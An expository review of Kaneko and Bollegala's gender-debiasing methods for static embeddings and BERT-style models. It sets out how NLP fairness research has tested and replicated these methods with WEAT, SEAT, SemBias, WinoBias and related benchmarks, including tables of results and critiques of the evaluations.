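# Danushka Bollegala and Masahiro Kaneko's debiasing methods: how NLP fairness research has used and tested them

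## Bias in word representations and the tests used to measure it

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, a word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from large bodies of text by tracking which words occur together, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors also pick up stereotypes in the text. Since 2016 researchers have proposed many ways to reduce such social biases, which is called debiasing, and many tests of how much bias remains. Masahiro Kaneko and Danushka Bollegala published three debiasing methods and one measure of bias between 2019 and 2022.

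The best-known example of a stereotyped association comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which examined word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so arithmetic on the vectors can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" When "computer programmer" replaces "king", the same arithmetic returns "homemaker". The researchers used an algorithm to generate 150 analogies of this kind from the pair "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers in the United States. For 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

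Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word a single vector, so "man" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb in "man the station". Models such as BERT produce contextualised embeddings, which depend on the sentence the word appears in. They pass the sentence through a stack of layers (24 in the large version of BERT), and each layer produces a new vector for each word. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are also masked language models, trained largely to predict words hidden from a sentence. Given "The chess player was ___", BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Bias is harder to locate in such a model because the same word may carry a stereotype in one sentence and none in another.

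Kaneko is first author on all four papers, and he and Bollegala released code for each. Kaneko was at Tokyo Metropolitan University for the first three and at the Tokyo Institute of Technology for the fourth. Bollegala is a professor at the University of Liverpool and also held a post at Amazon from the second paper on.

- ACL, July 2019: Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, introduced GP-GloVe, a treatment for gender bias in static embeddings.
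- EACL, April 2021: Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, replaced lists of biased words with dictionary definitions, again for static embeddings.
- EACL, April 2021: Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, turned to models such as BERT with a fine-tuning method (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), known from its code repository as Context-Debias.
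- AAAI, June 2022: Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Unmasking the Mask*, proposed All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), a measure of bias in masked language models. A preprint had been out since April 2021.

### Hard Debias, GN-GloVe and the clustering objection

GP-GloVe was judged against two earlier methods. Bolukbasi and colleagues developed the first, Hard Debias, and introduced the idea of a gender direction, on which most later work is based. They took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Researchers usually write this direction as g and measure a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along it.

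Hard Debias uses g in two steps. The first, neutralising, applies to words that have no gender by definition, such as "nurse". It replaces the word's vector w with w − (w · g)g and rescales the result to length 1, so the vector has no component along the gender direction. The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs of gendered words until every neutral word is equally close to both members. "Babysit", for instance, ends up no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalising also erases some differences in meaning, such as the use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". The group therefore also offered a softer version that removes less bias but keeps the vectors closer to the originals.

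In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticized Hard Debias for relying on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, since it mistreats any word the classifier gets wrong. They also objected that it removes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, confines gender to one part of the vector during training. It adds two terms to the GloVe objective. The first pushes male and female seed words apart in a single reserved coordinate, and the second keeps the remaining coordinates of neutral words perpendicular to the gender direction. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then drop the reserved coordinate. However, GN-GloVe has to learn its vectors from scratch, so it cannot debias existing embeddings.

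GN-GloVe and Hard Debias both reduce the bias they target. Zhao and colleagues measured how far occupation words pointed along the line from "he" to "she". The average was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after Hard Debias.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the gender direction indicates bias but doesn't contain all of it. Debiasing moves "nurse" away from explicitly feminine words, but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because the distances between most words hardly change. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used a standard clustering algorithm, without gender labels, to sort the debiased versions into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after Hard Debias and 85.6% in GN-GloVe, compared with about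 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others from their debiased vectors. It was right 88.9% of the time for Hard Debias and 96.5% for GN-GloVe.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed a similar problem, which they called indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" sits much closer to "softball" than to "football". They did not measure how much of this bias remained after debiasing, but Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that most of it did. In practice, a program that screens résumés could learn to prefer men from words that correlate with gender, even without using "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg's paper appeared in March 2019, a few months before GP-GloVe, and its argument is relevant to any method that defines bias by a direction.

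### Intrinsic tests

Tests of bias are either intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic tests measure bias in the embeddings or the language model itself. Extrinsic tests measure bias in a system that uses them to do a task, by checking whether it makes more mistakes when the right answer runs against a stereotype. Intrinsic tests take little time, while extrinsic tests usually require training a new system for every set of embeddings. But extrinsic tests come closer to measuring the harm that debiasing is supposed to prevent.

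The most widely used intrinsic test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair up ideas. It asks whether one set of target words, say European American first names, lies closer than another, say African American first names, to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace" as against unpleasant ones such as "murder". For each name w the test computes

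s(w) = (average similarity of w to the pleasant words) − (average similarity of w to the unpleasant words),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. Zero means no difference in association. A permutation test, which reshuffles the names between the groups at random, shows how easily chance could produce a gap as large. The original set contains ten such tests, several of them on gender. Gonen and Goldberg ran three of these with first names standing for the two genders, and all three still came out significant at the 5% level after Hard Debias and in GN-GloVe.

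May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended WEAT to models that encode whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into a template that adds little meaning, producing sentences such as "This is Katie." or "There is love.", and compares the sentence vectors. Papers on gender bias mostly report tests 6, 7 and 8, which compare how strongly male and female terms are associated with career versus family, mathematics versus art, and science versus art.

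May and colleagues, who introduced SEAT, warned that a significant result is evidence of bias but a null result is not evidence of its absence. Some of their own results were also inconsistent. Comparing mathematics with art should give much the same result as comparing science with art, but for BERT the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14. They suspected that cosine similarity might be an unsuitable measure for such models. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT. It reports that SEAT finds no significant bias in a debiased BERT on four of six test sets, but this is weak support because successful debiasing would produce the same result. Its stronger evidence is that scores change erratically when the templates contain more context, which fits the inconsistency May and colleagues found.

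SemBias, which Zhao and colleagues built to evaluate GN-GloVe, is a multiple-choice analogy test. Each of its 440 items offers four word pairs, for example "waiter–waitress", "doctor–nurse", "dog–cat" and "cup–lid". The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference is closest in direction to the difference between "he" and "she". The correct answer here is "waiter–waitress", where gender is part of the definition, and not the stereotype "doctor–nurse". Ordinary GloVe chose the definitional pair 80.2% of the time and GN-GloVe 97.7%. On a subset of 40 items, built from two definitional pairs that GN-GloVe had not seen in training, GN-GloVe scored 75% and ordinary GloVe 57.5%. Unlike WEAT, SemBias gives credit for keeping legitimate gender information. But it also uses "he" minus "she" as its reference, so it relies on the definition of bias that Gonen and Goldberg criticised.

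Masked language models can be tested differently because they assign probabilities to words. Early tests used artificial templates. According to Kaneko and Bollegala's Context-Debias paper, Kurita and colleagues gave BERT sentences like "___ is a nurse" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female pronoun. Two datasets from 2020 replaced the templates with sentences written by crowd workers. The first, StereoSet, covers gender, profession, race and religion. Its sentence-level items give the model three candidate words to fill a gap, as in "The chess player was ___". One fits a stereotype, another contradicts it, and a third, such as "fox", makes no sense and tests whether the model can handle language at all.

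CrowS-Pairs, the other dataset, contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. One pair matches "Women are always too sensitive about things" with the same sentence about men. The pairs cover nine types of bias, including race (about a third of the pairs), age, disability and physical appearance. On both datasets, the main score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 50 counts as unbiased. AUL uses a different way to calculate this preference from the model's probabilities.

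### Extrinsic tests

WinoBias tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", the pronoun refers to the CEO, and a system that relies on stereotypes will get this right. If "she" replaces "he", the correct answer is still the CEO, but the stereotype favors the receptionist. The test score is the difference in F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed links against false ones, between sentences that match the stereotype and sentences that reverse it. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world, while grammar alone is enough to resolve Type 2 sentences.

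Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 30.2 points on the Type 1 sentences with ordinary GloVe vectors. Hard Debias reduced it to 15.7 points and GN-GloVe to 20.5. Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, trained their own GloVe vectors and measured a gap of only 20.5 points before any debiasing. Because baselines vary between papers, a method's score is informative mainly when compared with baselines from the same experiment.

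Dev and colleagues based their test on natural language inference, in which a system classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. In *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Dawkins (2021) gives the example of "A doctor prepared a meal" followed by "A man prepared a meal". The right answer is neutral, since doctors can be of any gender, but a system with biased embeddings tends to predict an implication, and a contradiction when the second sentence mentions a woman. The test set contains more than 1.9 million such pairs, generated from lists of occupations, verbs and objects.

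Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a test is intrinsic or extrinsic. Kaneko and Bollegala list gender analogies among the extrinsic tasks in their dictionary paper, whereas Dawkins classifies SemBias, a gender-analogy test, as intrinsic. Dawkins's classification seems better because SemBias tests only the vectors.

There is good evidence that the two kinds of test often disagree, which makes the distinction between them more important. Du and Joseph designed a method specifically to break up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found. After they applied it, clustering recovered the original gender leaning of only 55.6% of the words, barely better than guessing. But the gap on WinoBias was 13.9 points, close to the 14.4 points they measured for Hard Debias, which leaves the clusters largely intact. Debiasing can also remove useful information along with the bias. Accuracy at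 judging the sentiment of film reviews dropped from 80.9% to 68.5% on one of two datasets.

Dawkins reached a similar result with a new inference test, in which a system judges whether "A person prepared a meal" implies "He prepared a meal" or "She prepared a meal". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system gave the first implication a probability of 0.93 and the second 0.24, although neither follows. Dawkins found that none of five existing intrinsic measures, including SemBias and clustering, predicted which debiased embeddings would do well on this test.

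## GP-GloVe and dictionary-based debiasing: static embeddings

### How GP-GloVe works

Earlier debiasing methods sort words into gendered and neutral. Kaneko and Bollegala argued that this fails to separate stereotypes from harmless gender associations. "Beard" is associated with men and "bikini" with women, but neither association is unfair, and a recommendation system might need both. The associations of "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women are stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala designed GP-GloVe (short for "gender-preserving GloVe") to remove gender from "nurse" while keeping it in "bikini".

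The method needs four lists of words. The feminine and masculine lists contain 223 words each and come from Zhao and colleagues' work on GN-GloVe. Two annotators picked the neutral list's 1,031 words from the 3,000 most frequent in English. The stereotypical list contains 166 professions compiled by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and Kaneko and Bollegala used it again in Context-Debias.

An autoencoder, a neural network in two halves, produces the new vectors. The encoder E turns each 300-number GloVe vector w into a debiased embedding of the same size, E(w), and the decoder D is trained to rebuild w from E(w). Training minimises four losses at once.

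The first two involve small networks that predict gender. C_f takes E(w) and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how feminine the word is. Its loss is

L_f = Σ (C_f(E(w)) − 1)² over the feminine words + Σ C_f(E(w))² over all other words.

L_f is low when the encoded vectors still show which words are feminine. L_m does the same for masculine words with a second predictor, C_m. The orthogonality loss deals with the neutral and stereotypical words:

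L_g = Σ (v · E(w))² over the neutral and stereotypical words,

where v is the gender direction, the average difference between the encoded vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she". It is zero when none of these words points along v at all. The reconstruction loss, L_r = Σ ‖D(E(w)) − w‖² over the whole vocabulary, protects the rest of each word's meaning. The network minimises the weighted sum

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r.

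Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights using 80 held-out words, 20 from each list. They set each of the three gender losses to 0.0001 and reconstruction to 1.0, because larger gender weights made the original vectors harder to rebuild. The losses have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each loss contributes. But such small gender weights raise the question of how much GP-GloVe differs from an autoencoder with no gender losses.

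### GP-GloVe and a plain autoencoder

Kaneko and Bollegala's main evidence comes from SemBias, the multiple-choice analogy test. Ordinary GloVe chose the stereotyped pair in 10.9% of the 440 items and GP-GloVe in 8.0%. They also trained the autoencoder on the reconstruction loss alone, and it chose the stereotyped pair in 8.2%, so the gender losses account for a difference of only about one item. Correct, definitional answers rose from 80.2% with GloVe to 82.7% with the plain autoencoder and 84.3% with GP-GloVe, so the gender losses added seven correct answers. Kaneko and Bollegala mark GP-GloVe's rise in correct answers over GloVe as statistically significant, but not its fall in stereotyped ones.

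Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, later ran the same comparison with Kaneko and Bollegala's code. They needed baselines for their own method, presented in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*. Their method builds an opposite-gender version of each neutral word and uses the midpoint between the two. The plain autoencoder gave 35 stereotyped answers and GP-GloVe gave 36, and both gave the same number of correct answers. On five WEAT tests, their effect sizes differed by at most 0.014. Although Shin and colleagues were promoting a competitor to GP-GloVe, they had nothing to gain from a tie between it and the plain autoencoder, so the result is good evidence that the gender losses barely change the English vectors.

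The autoencoder itself degrades the vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala had found only small losses of meaning, with accuracy falling from 70.3% to 69.9% on one large set of analogies and from 53.8% to 51.3% on another. Shin and colleagues found larger losses when they tested systems that used the vectors. F1 for labelling parts of speech fell by 2.9% with both GP-GloVe and the plain autoencoder, compared with 0.7% for Hard Debias. F1 for recognising names of people and places fell by 1.6% with GP-GloVe and 1.7% with the plain autoencoder, but hardly fell with Hard Debias.

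Shin and colleagues also translated SemBias into Spanish and Korean and applied the method to vectors from fastText, another embedding algorithm. In Spanish, stereotyped answers fell slightly, from 17.4% to 15.9%. In Korean, they doubled, from 7.5% to 15.6%, and correct answers dropped from 80.4% to 55.9%. The plain autoencoder reduced correct answers in Korean almost as much but produced fewer stereotyped ones (11.9%), so the gender losses seem to have made the results worse.

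In another experiment, 18 people judged 84 analogies generated from seven embeddings. The experiment tested Kaneko and Bollegala's method only as applied on top of GN-GloVe, and that version came last both for freedom from gender bias and for whether the analogies made sense. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of autoencoders because there were only about a dozen analogies per embedding.

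### Independent tests of the released embeddings

Other groups tested the GP-GloVe vectors that Kaneko and Bollegala had released, which rules out mistakes in rerunning the code. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the most informative test in *Double-Hard Debias*, which introduced a rival method. They argued that Hard Debias works poorly because the frequency of words in the training text distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, against 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method removes a direction associated with word frequency before applying Hard Debias.

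The table gives their main results, which are the F1 gaps on WinoBias, the WEAT effect size for mathematics versus arts, and the clustering accuracy for the 1,000 most biased words. Lower figures indicate less bias in every column.

| Embedding | WinoBias Type 1 gap | WinoBias Type 2 gap | WEAT, maths/arts | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 15.2 | 0.55 | 100% |
| GP-GloVe | 20.0 | 8.6 | 0.87 | 100% |
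| GN-GloVe | 12.0 | 6.9 | 1.21 | 100% |
| GP method on GN-GloVe | 15.0 | 9.2 | 1.42 | 100% |
| Hard Debias | 19.7 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 62.1% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 55.5% |

The strongest independent result in GP-GloVe's favor is on WinoBias, where it closed almost a third of the Type 1 gap, about as much as Hard Debias. F1 on an ordinary coreference test fell only from 66.5 to 66.1. However, Wang and colleagues did not test a plain autoencoder for comparison, so the improvement may not come from the gender losses.

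The result for GN-GloVe is less encouraging. When Kaneko and Bollegala applied their method to vectors that GN-GloVe had already debiased, stereotyped answers on SemBias fell from 1.4% to 1.1%, and they concluded that the method could filter out leftover bias. But in the coreference system, the same step widened the Type 1 gap from 12.0 to 15.0 and the Type 2 gap from 6.9 to 9.2. Part of this increase may be noise, because Wang and colleagues give one figure per embedding and do not report the spread between training runs. However, the improvement on SemBias amounted to a single item, which is little reason to expect less bias in a real task.

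GP-GloVe showed no benefit in tests of the vectors themselves. With first names representing the two genders, the WEAT effect for career versus family stayed at 1.81. The effect for mathematics versus arts rose enough to become statistically significant (p fell from 0.14 to 0.04). Clustering still separated the male-biased and female-biased words perfectly, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection fully applies to GP-GloVe.

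Wang and colleagues' clustering scores for their own method are less reliable. Double-Hard Debias tries candidate directions and removes the one that gives the lowest clustering accuracy, so the test partly repeats the criterion used to choose the direction. In a replication, *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021) could not reproduce those scores. They obtained 74.1% for Double-Hard Debias, 80.2% for Hard Debias and, again, 100% for GP-GloVe. They noted that the original paper did not specify the random seed or say whether the vectors had been rescaled. They could not run the coreference code, so the replication did not test the WinoBias figures.

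Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) took a different approach to the clustering problem in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* For each word, their measure counts how many of its 100 nearest neighbours lose more than a set share of their similarity to it when the gender direction is removed from both vectors. A weighted average over the vocabulary gives a score between 0 and 1.

At the lowest of three thresholds, ordinary GloVe scored 0.115 and GP-GloVe 0.145. GP-GloVe was also worse at the other two thresholds, so its words had slightly more gendered neighbours than before treatment. Kumar and colleagues' own method, RAN-Debias, scored 0.040, but it explicitly pushes words away from such neighbours, which gives it an advantage on this measure but doesn't affect the comparison between GP-GloVe and GloVe. Kumar and colleagues said GP-GloVe did poorly because it depends heavily on the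 right seed words and does nothing to separate "nurse" from "receptionist".

Dawkins included GP-GloVe in her test of whether an inference system treats "a person" as a man. Her error score measures how far the system's probabilities are from giving the neutral answer a probability of 1. For nouns such as "man" and "lady", the error rose from 0.182 with GloVe to 0.336 with GP-GloVe, the highest error among the nine debiased versions she tested. For pronouns, it fell from 0.865 to 0.758, but the system with GP-GloVe still gave an average probability of 0.73 that "a person" implies "he" and 0.30 that it implies "she".

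None of the nine versions fixed the problem. Dawkins also replaced the gendered words with occupations and compared the system's answers for stereotypically male and female jobs. The difference was 0.216 with GloVe and 0.229 with GP-GloVe, so the debiasing did not reduce the stereotypes it was designed to remove.

### How dictionary-based debiasing works

GP-GloVe can only remove a bias that someone has described with word lists, and its lists cover only gender. Kaneko and Bollegala's second method uses dictionary definitions instead. They assumed that a definition gives a word's meaning without the prejudices of the texts where the word appears, so definitions can guide what to keep in the embedding without anyone having to list the biases to remove.

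The definitions come from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each word w, the method combines the vectors of the words in its definition into one vector, s, in which rare words count for more than common ones. An encoder E again produces the debiased embedding, and this time there are two decoders, D_c and D_d. The three losses for each word are

J_c = ‖w − D_c(E(w))‖²,

J_d = ‖s − D_d(E(w))‖²,

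J_a = (E(φ) · E(w))².

J_c is the reconstruction loss from GP-GloVe. J_d is low when the definition can be recovered from the debiased vector. In J_a, φ is the part of the original vector that points away from the definition. If s has length 1,

φ = w − (w · s)s.

Suppose w = (2, 1) and s = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then w · s = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of w along the definition vector s is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from w leaves φ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to s, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The loss J_a encodes φ and penalises any overlap between the result and the debiased vector.

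The method thus treats anything the definition leaves out as bias. This is a crude assumption, because a definition of "nurse" also leaves out harmless facts about hospitals and shifts. Kaneko and Bollegala note that word vectors often contain far more meaning than dictionaries do, and rely on J_c to preserve it.

The weights again favor reconstruction, with 0.99998 for J_c and 0.00001 for each of the others. Kaneko and Bollegala say that the two small terms still matter because the losses have different scales, and they give scale factors of 0.005 for J_c, 0.269 for J_d and 21.2 for J_a. Multiplied by the weights, these become roughly 0.005, 0.000003 and 0.0002, so the reconstruction loss still outweighs J_a by more than 20 to 1 and J_d by more than 1,000 to 1.

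The encoder learns from between 54,000 and 65,000 dictionary words, depending on the embedding, and can then process any vector, including vectors for words that aren't in WordNet. Training takes less than an hour on one graphics card.

The assumption that dictionaries are unbiased doesn't always hold. Kaneko and Bollegala found that several occupations still pointed strongly towards the female end of the gender direction after debiasing, and they suspected that the dictionary definitions were the cause. One WordNet definition of "nurse" is "a woman who is the custodian of children", and "homemaker" is defined as "a wife who manages a household while her husband earns the family income". They suggested combining several dictionaries.

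Kumar and colleagues had already taken a similar precaution in RAN-Debias, which uses dictionaries to identify words that are gendered by definition and leave them alone. Because Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed gendered definitions in WordNet, such as the one for "vest", RAN-Debias exempts a word on these grounds only if both WordNet and the Oxford dictionary define it in gendered terms. A biased entry in one dictionary is therefore not enough to exempt a word, whereas in dictionary-based debiasing it directly shapes the new vector.

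### Results of dictionary-based debiasing

Kaneko and Bollegala tested the method on word2vec, fastText and a version of GloVe trained on web pages from Common Crawl. Across eight WEAT tests and three embeddings, the effect size moved closer to zero in 20 of 24 cases. The test comparing European American and African American names showed some of the largest improvements, with the effect size falling from 0.46 to 0.16 in word2vec and from 1.33 to 1.04 in GloVe. GP-GloVe cannot target racial bias.

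The main exceptions were all in GloVe. On two tests of gender bias, the effect for mathematics versus art nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.82, and the effect for science versus art rose from 1.21 to 1.44. Kaneko and Bollegala don't explain why these effects grew.

Gains on the other tests were small. Stereotyped answers on SemBias fell by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, or three to five items. Five of the six WinoBias gaps narrowed, by at most 2.6 points, and the Type 1 gap for fastText stayed at 18.1. The method did better at preserving meaning. On SimLex, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human ratings rose for all three embeddings, from 39.5 to 45.1 for GloVe. Definitions probably supply information about meaning that the original vectors lacked.

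Kaneko and Bollegala also compared their two methods on five WEAT tests, using the GloVe vectors from the GN-GloVe project. They concluded that only the dictionary method reduced every bias, which is correct but makes it look better than it was. GP-GloVe left smaller effect sizes on three of the five tests, including both gender tests: 0.21 against 0.35 for mathematics versus art, and 0.78 against 1.05 for science versus art. It did worse only on the tests of whether flowers are more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, and few people would want to remove those associations.

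These figures also conflict with the independent tests of GP-GloVe. Kaneko and Bollegala report that it lowered the effect for mathematics versus art from 0.49 to 0.21, but Wang and colleagues found that the effect rose from 0.55 to 0.87, and Shin and colleagues found that it rose from 0.49 to 0.97. The choice of words to represent each gender may explain the difference. If so, WEAT results for GP-GloVe depend too much on the word list to show that it reduces bias.

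The outside comparisons of GP-GloVe do not include its successor, the dictionary method. Those by Wang, Kumar and Shin and their colleagues predate it, and Dawkins did not test it. Kaneko and Bollegala, with Okazaki, later tested their own dictionary method in *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings* (2022), alongside Hard Debias and iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender and removes the direction the classifier relies on. They did not test GP-GloVe.

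Averaged over four embeddings, the dictionary method removed the least bias on all three bias measures. It reduced the mean WEAT effect on gender tests from 1.22 to 0.97, compared with 0.93 for Hard Debias and 0.91 for INLP. On the Word Association Test, which compares vectors with gender associations from a large survey of people, it lowered the correlation from 0.52 to 0.51, while INLP lowered it to 0.43. But only the dictionary method clearly improved agreement with human similarity ratings, from 44.1 to 47.2 on SimLex.

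The study was mainly about meta-embeddings, which merge several embeddings into one. Averaging the four embeddings without debiasing them raised the mean WEAT effect to 1.46. Kaneko and colleagues also proved that averaging two embeddings debiased with Hard Debias can bring gender bias back, because each may still have a component along the other's gender direction. Debiasing both before and after merging usually worked best. With the dictionary method, this gave a WEAT effect of 0.89, compared with 1.01 for debiasing only before merging and 0.97 for debiasing only after.

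They also merged three versions of the same embedding, each debiased by a different method. For GloVe, the WEAT effect was 1.17 originally, 1.01 on average after debiasing with a single method, and 0.90 after merging all three versions. The other three embeddings showed the same pattern. Dictionary-based debiasing may therefore be more useful combined with other methods than alone, although they don't report results for a merge without it.

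## Context-Debias: fine-tuning language models to remove gender bias

### How Context-Debias works

Kaneko and Bollegala's first two methods correct a fixed table of vectors. BERT has no such table, so Context-Debias changes the model's parameters. Kaneko and Bollegala chose fine-tuning because it takes far less computation than retraining the model on gender-balanced text.

The method uses lists of feminine words, masculine words and stereotypical professions. Kaneko and Bollegala searched a corpus of news commentary for sentences containing these words and left out sentences with several of them because they were ambiguous. They found 11,023 sentences with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a profession.

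For each gendered word a, the method averages the vectors that layer i of the model produces for it:

v_i(a) = average of E_i(a, x) over all sentences x that contain a,

where E_i(a, x) is the vector for a in sentence x. The debiasing loss then compares these averages with the vectors for each profession t:

L_i = Σ (v_i(a) · E_i(t, x))² over all professions t, sentences x that contain t, and gendered words a.

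It is zero when every profession's vector is perpendicular to the average vector of every gendered word. A second loss penalises drift from the original model:

L_reg = Σ ‖E_i(w, x) − E_i^pre(w, x)‖² over all layers i and all words w in the sentences with gendered words,

where E_i^pre gives the vectors from before debiasing. Fine-tuning minimises

L = 0.2 L_i + 0.8 L_reg.

Kaneko and Bollegala chose these weights using development data for SEAT-6, the sentence test on careers and family, so the method may do slightly better on that test than on others.

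The debiasing loss penalizes more than a gender direction. Suppose the vector for "he" is (3, 1) and the vector for "she" is (3, −1). They differ only in the second coordinate, so a profession with the vector (2, 0) is already neutral between them. But its dot product with each vector is 6, so the loss is 36 + 36 = 72. The loss reaches zero only if the profession's first coordinate is also zero, yet "he" and "she" share that coordinate, and it might simply indicate that a word refers to a person.

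Kaneko and Bollegala tested six settings. They applied the debiasing loss to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, using either the profession word's vector (token level) or the vectors of every word in its sentence (sentence level). They recommended the token-level version on all layers.

### Original results and the random-word control

The table shows results for the recommended version before and after debiasing. SEAT effects closer to zero indicate less bias. The task average covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The last column gives the same average for a control described below.

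| Model | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Task average | Task average, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04 → 0.68 | 0.18 → −0.09 | 0.81 → 0.60 | 75.8 → 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21 → 0.51 | 1.34 → 0.15 | 1.01 → 0.02 | 80.6 → 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 1.12 → 0.18 | 79.2 → 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 → 0.70 | 0.31 → −0.83 | 0.74 → −0.66 | 70.9 → 71.5 | 71.6 |
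| ELECTRA | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.15 | 72.0 → 73.6 | 72.6 |

BERT lost little of its ability, but two of its three bias effects remained statistically significant. Bias fell much more in RoBERTa and ALBERT, but so did their ability. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 93.8% to 78.1%. ELECTRA had little bias to begin with, and its higher task average comes mostly from one very small test, whose result Kaneko and Bollegala call insignificant.

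The method overcorrected DistilBERT, moving the SEAT-7 effect from 0.31 to −0.83, a larger association in the opposite direction. Kaneko and Bollegala summarize bias by counting significant effects, but they don't mark any negative effect as significant, however large, so the count apparently misses reversed stereotypes.

For the control, they drew both the "gendered" words and the "professions" at random from the combined lists and debiased the models as before. RoBERTa and ALBERT did even worse on the tasks than they had with the real lists. This supports Kaneko and Bollegala's suspicion that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning, since the damage seems to come from the procedure and not from the loss of gender information.

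The control also accounts for much of the improvement on Dev and colleagues' inference test, where "neutral" is always the right answer. The average probability of that answer was 82.3% with ordinary BERT, 85.8% with the control and 87.8% with the real lists, so the real lists added only 2.0 points of the 5.5-point gain. The share of pairs for which "neutral" was the model's top answer hardly changed, from 96.4% with both ordinary BERT and the control to 96.8% with the real lists.

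However, the random control draws on the same words, so some of its pairings still push a profession away from a gendered word, which may remove some gender bias. A control with unrelated words, such as fruit and furniture, would have been more informative. Kaneko and Bollegala concluded that random words had some effect on BERT but none on the other models. Their figures for RoBERTa are less clear, since the control cut the SEAT-7 effect from 1.34 to 0.40 and the SEAT-8 effect from 1.01 to 0.39, while SEAT-6 rose to 1.39.

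### Use as a baseline

Context-Debias soon became a standard baseline for new debiasing methods, and other groups also reused its word lists. How well it did in comparisons depended heavily on whether researchers copied its published scores, tested the released model or reran the code.

Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) introduced *Auto-Debias*, which needs no collection of sentences. It searches for prompts that make a model's completions for "he" and "she" differ as much as possible, then fine-tunes the model until the completions agree. They reported far less bias than with Context-Debias, but the Context-Debias scores they copied were for the sentence-level version on all layers, not the token-level version that Kaneko and Bollegala recommended. The table gives the average absolute effect size on SEAT-6, 7 and 8.

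| Model | Context-Debias, as copied | Context-Debias, recommended version | Auto-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| ALBERT | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa | 1.09 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

With the right scores, Auto-Debias keeps a clear lead only on BERT. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the two papers report different scores for the models before debiasing. The SEAT-6 effect for ordinary BERT is 0.48 in Guo and colleagues' paper and 1.04 in Kaneko and Bollegala's, so the two groups probably computed the test differently. Guo and colleagues also report that Auto-Debias doesn't reduce performance on GLUE, whereas Context-Debias lowered the scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT by about 12 points each.

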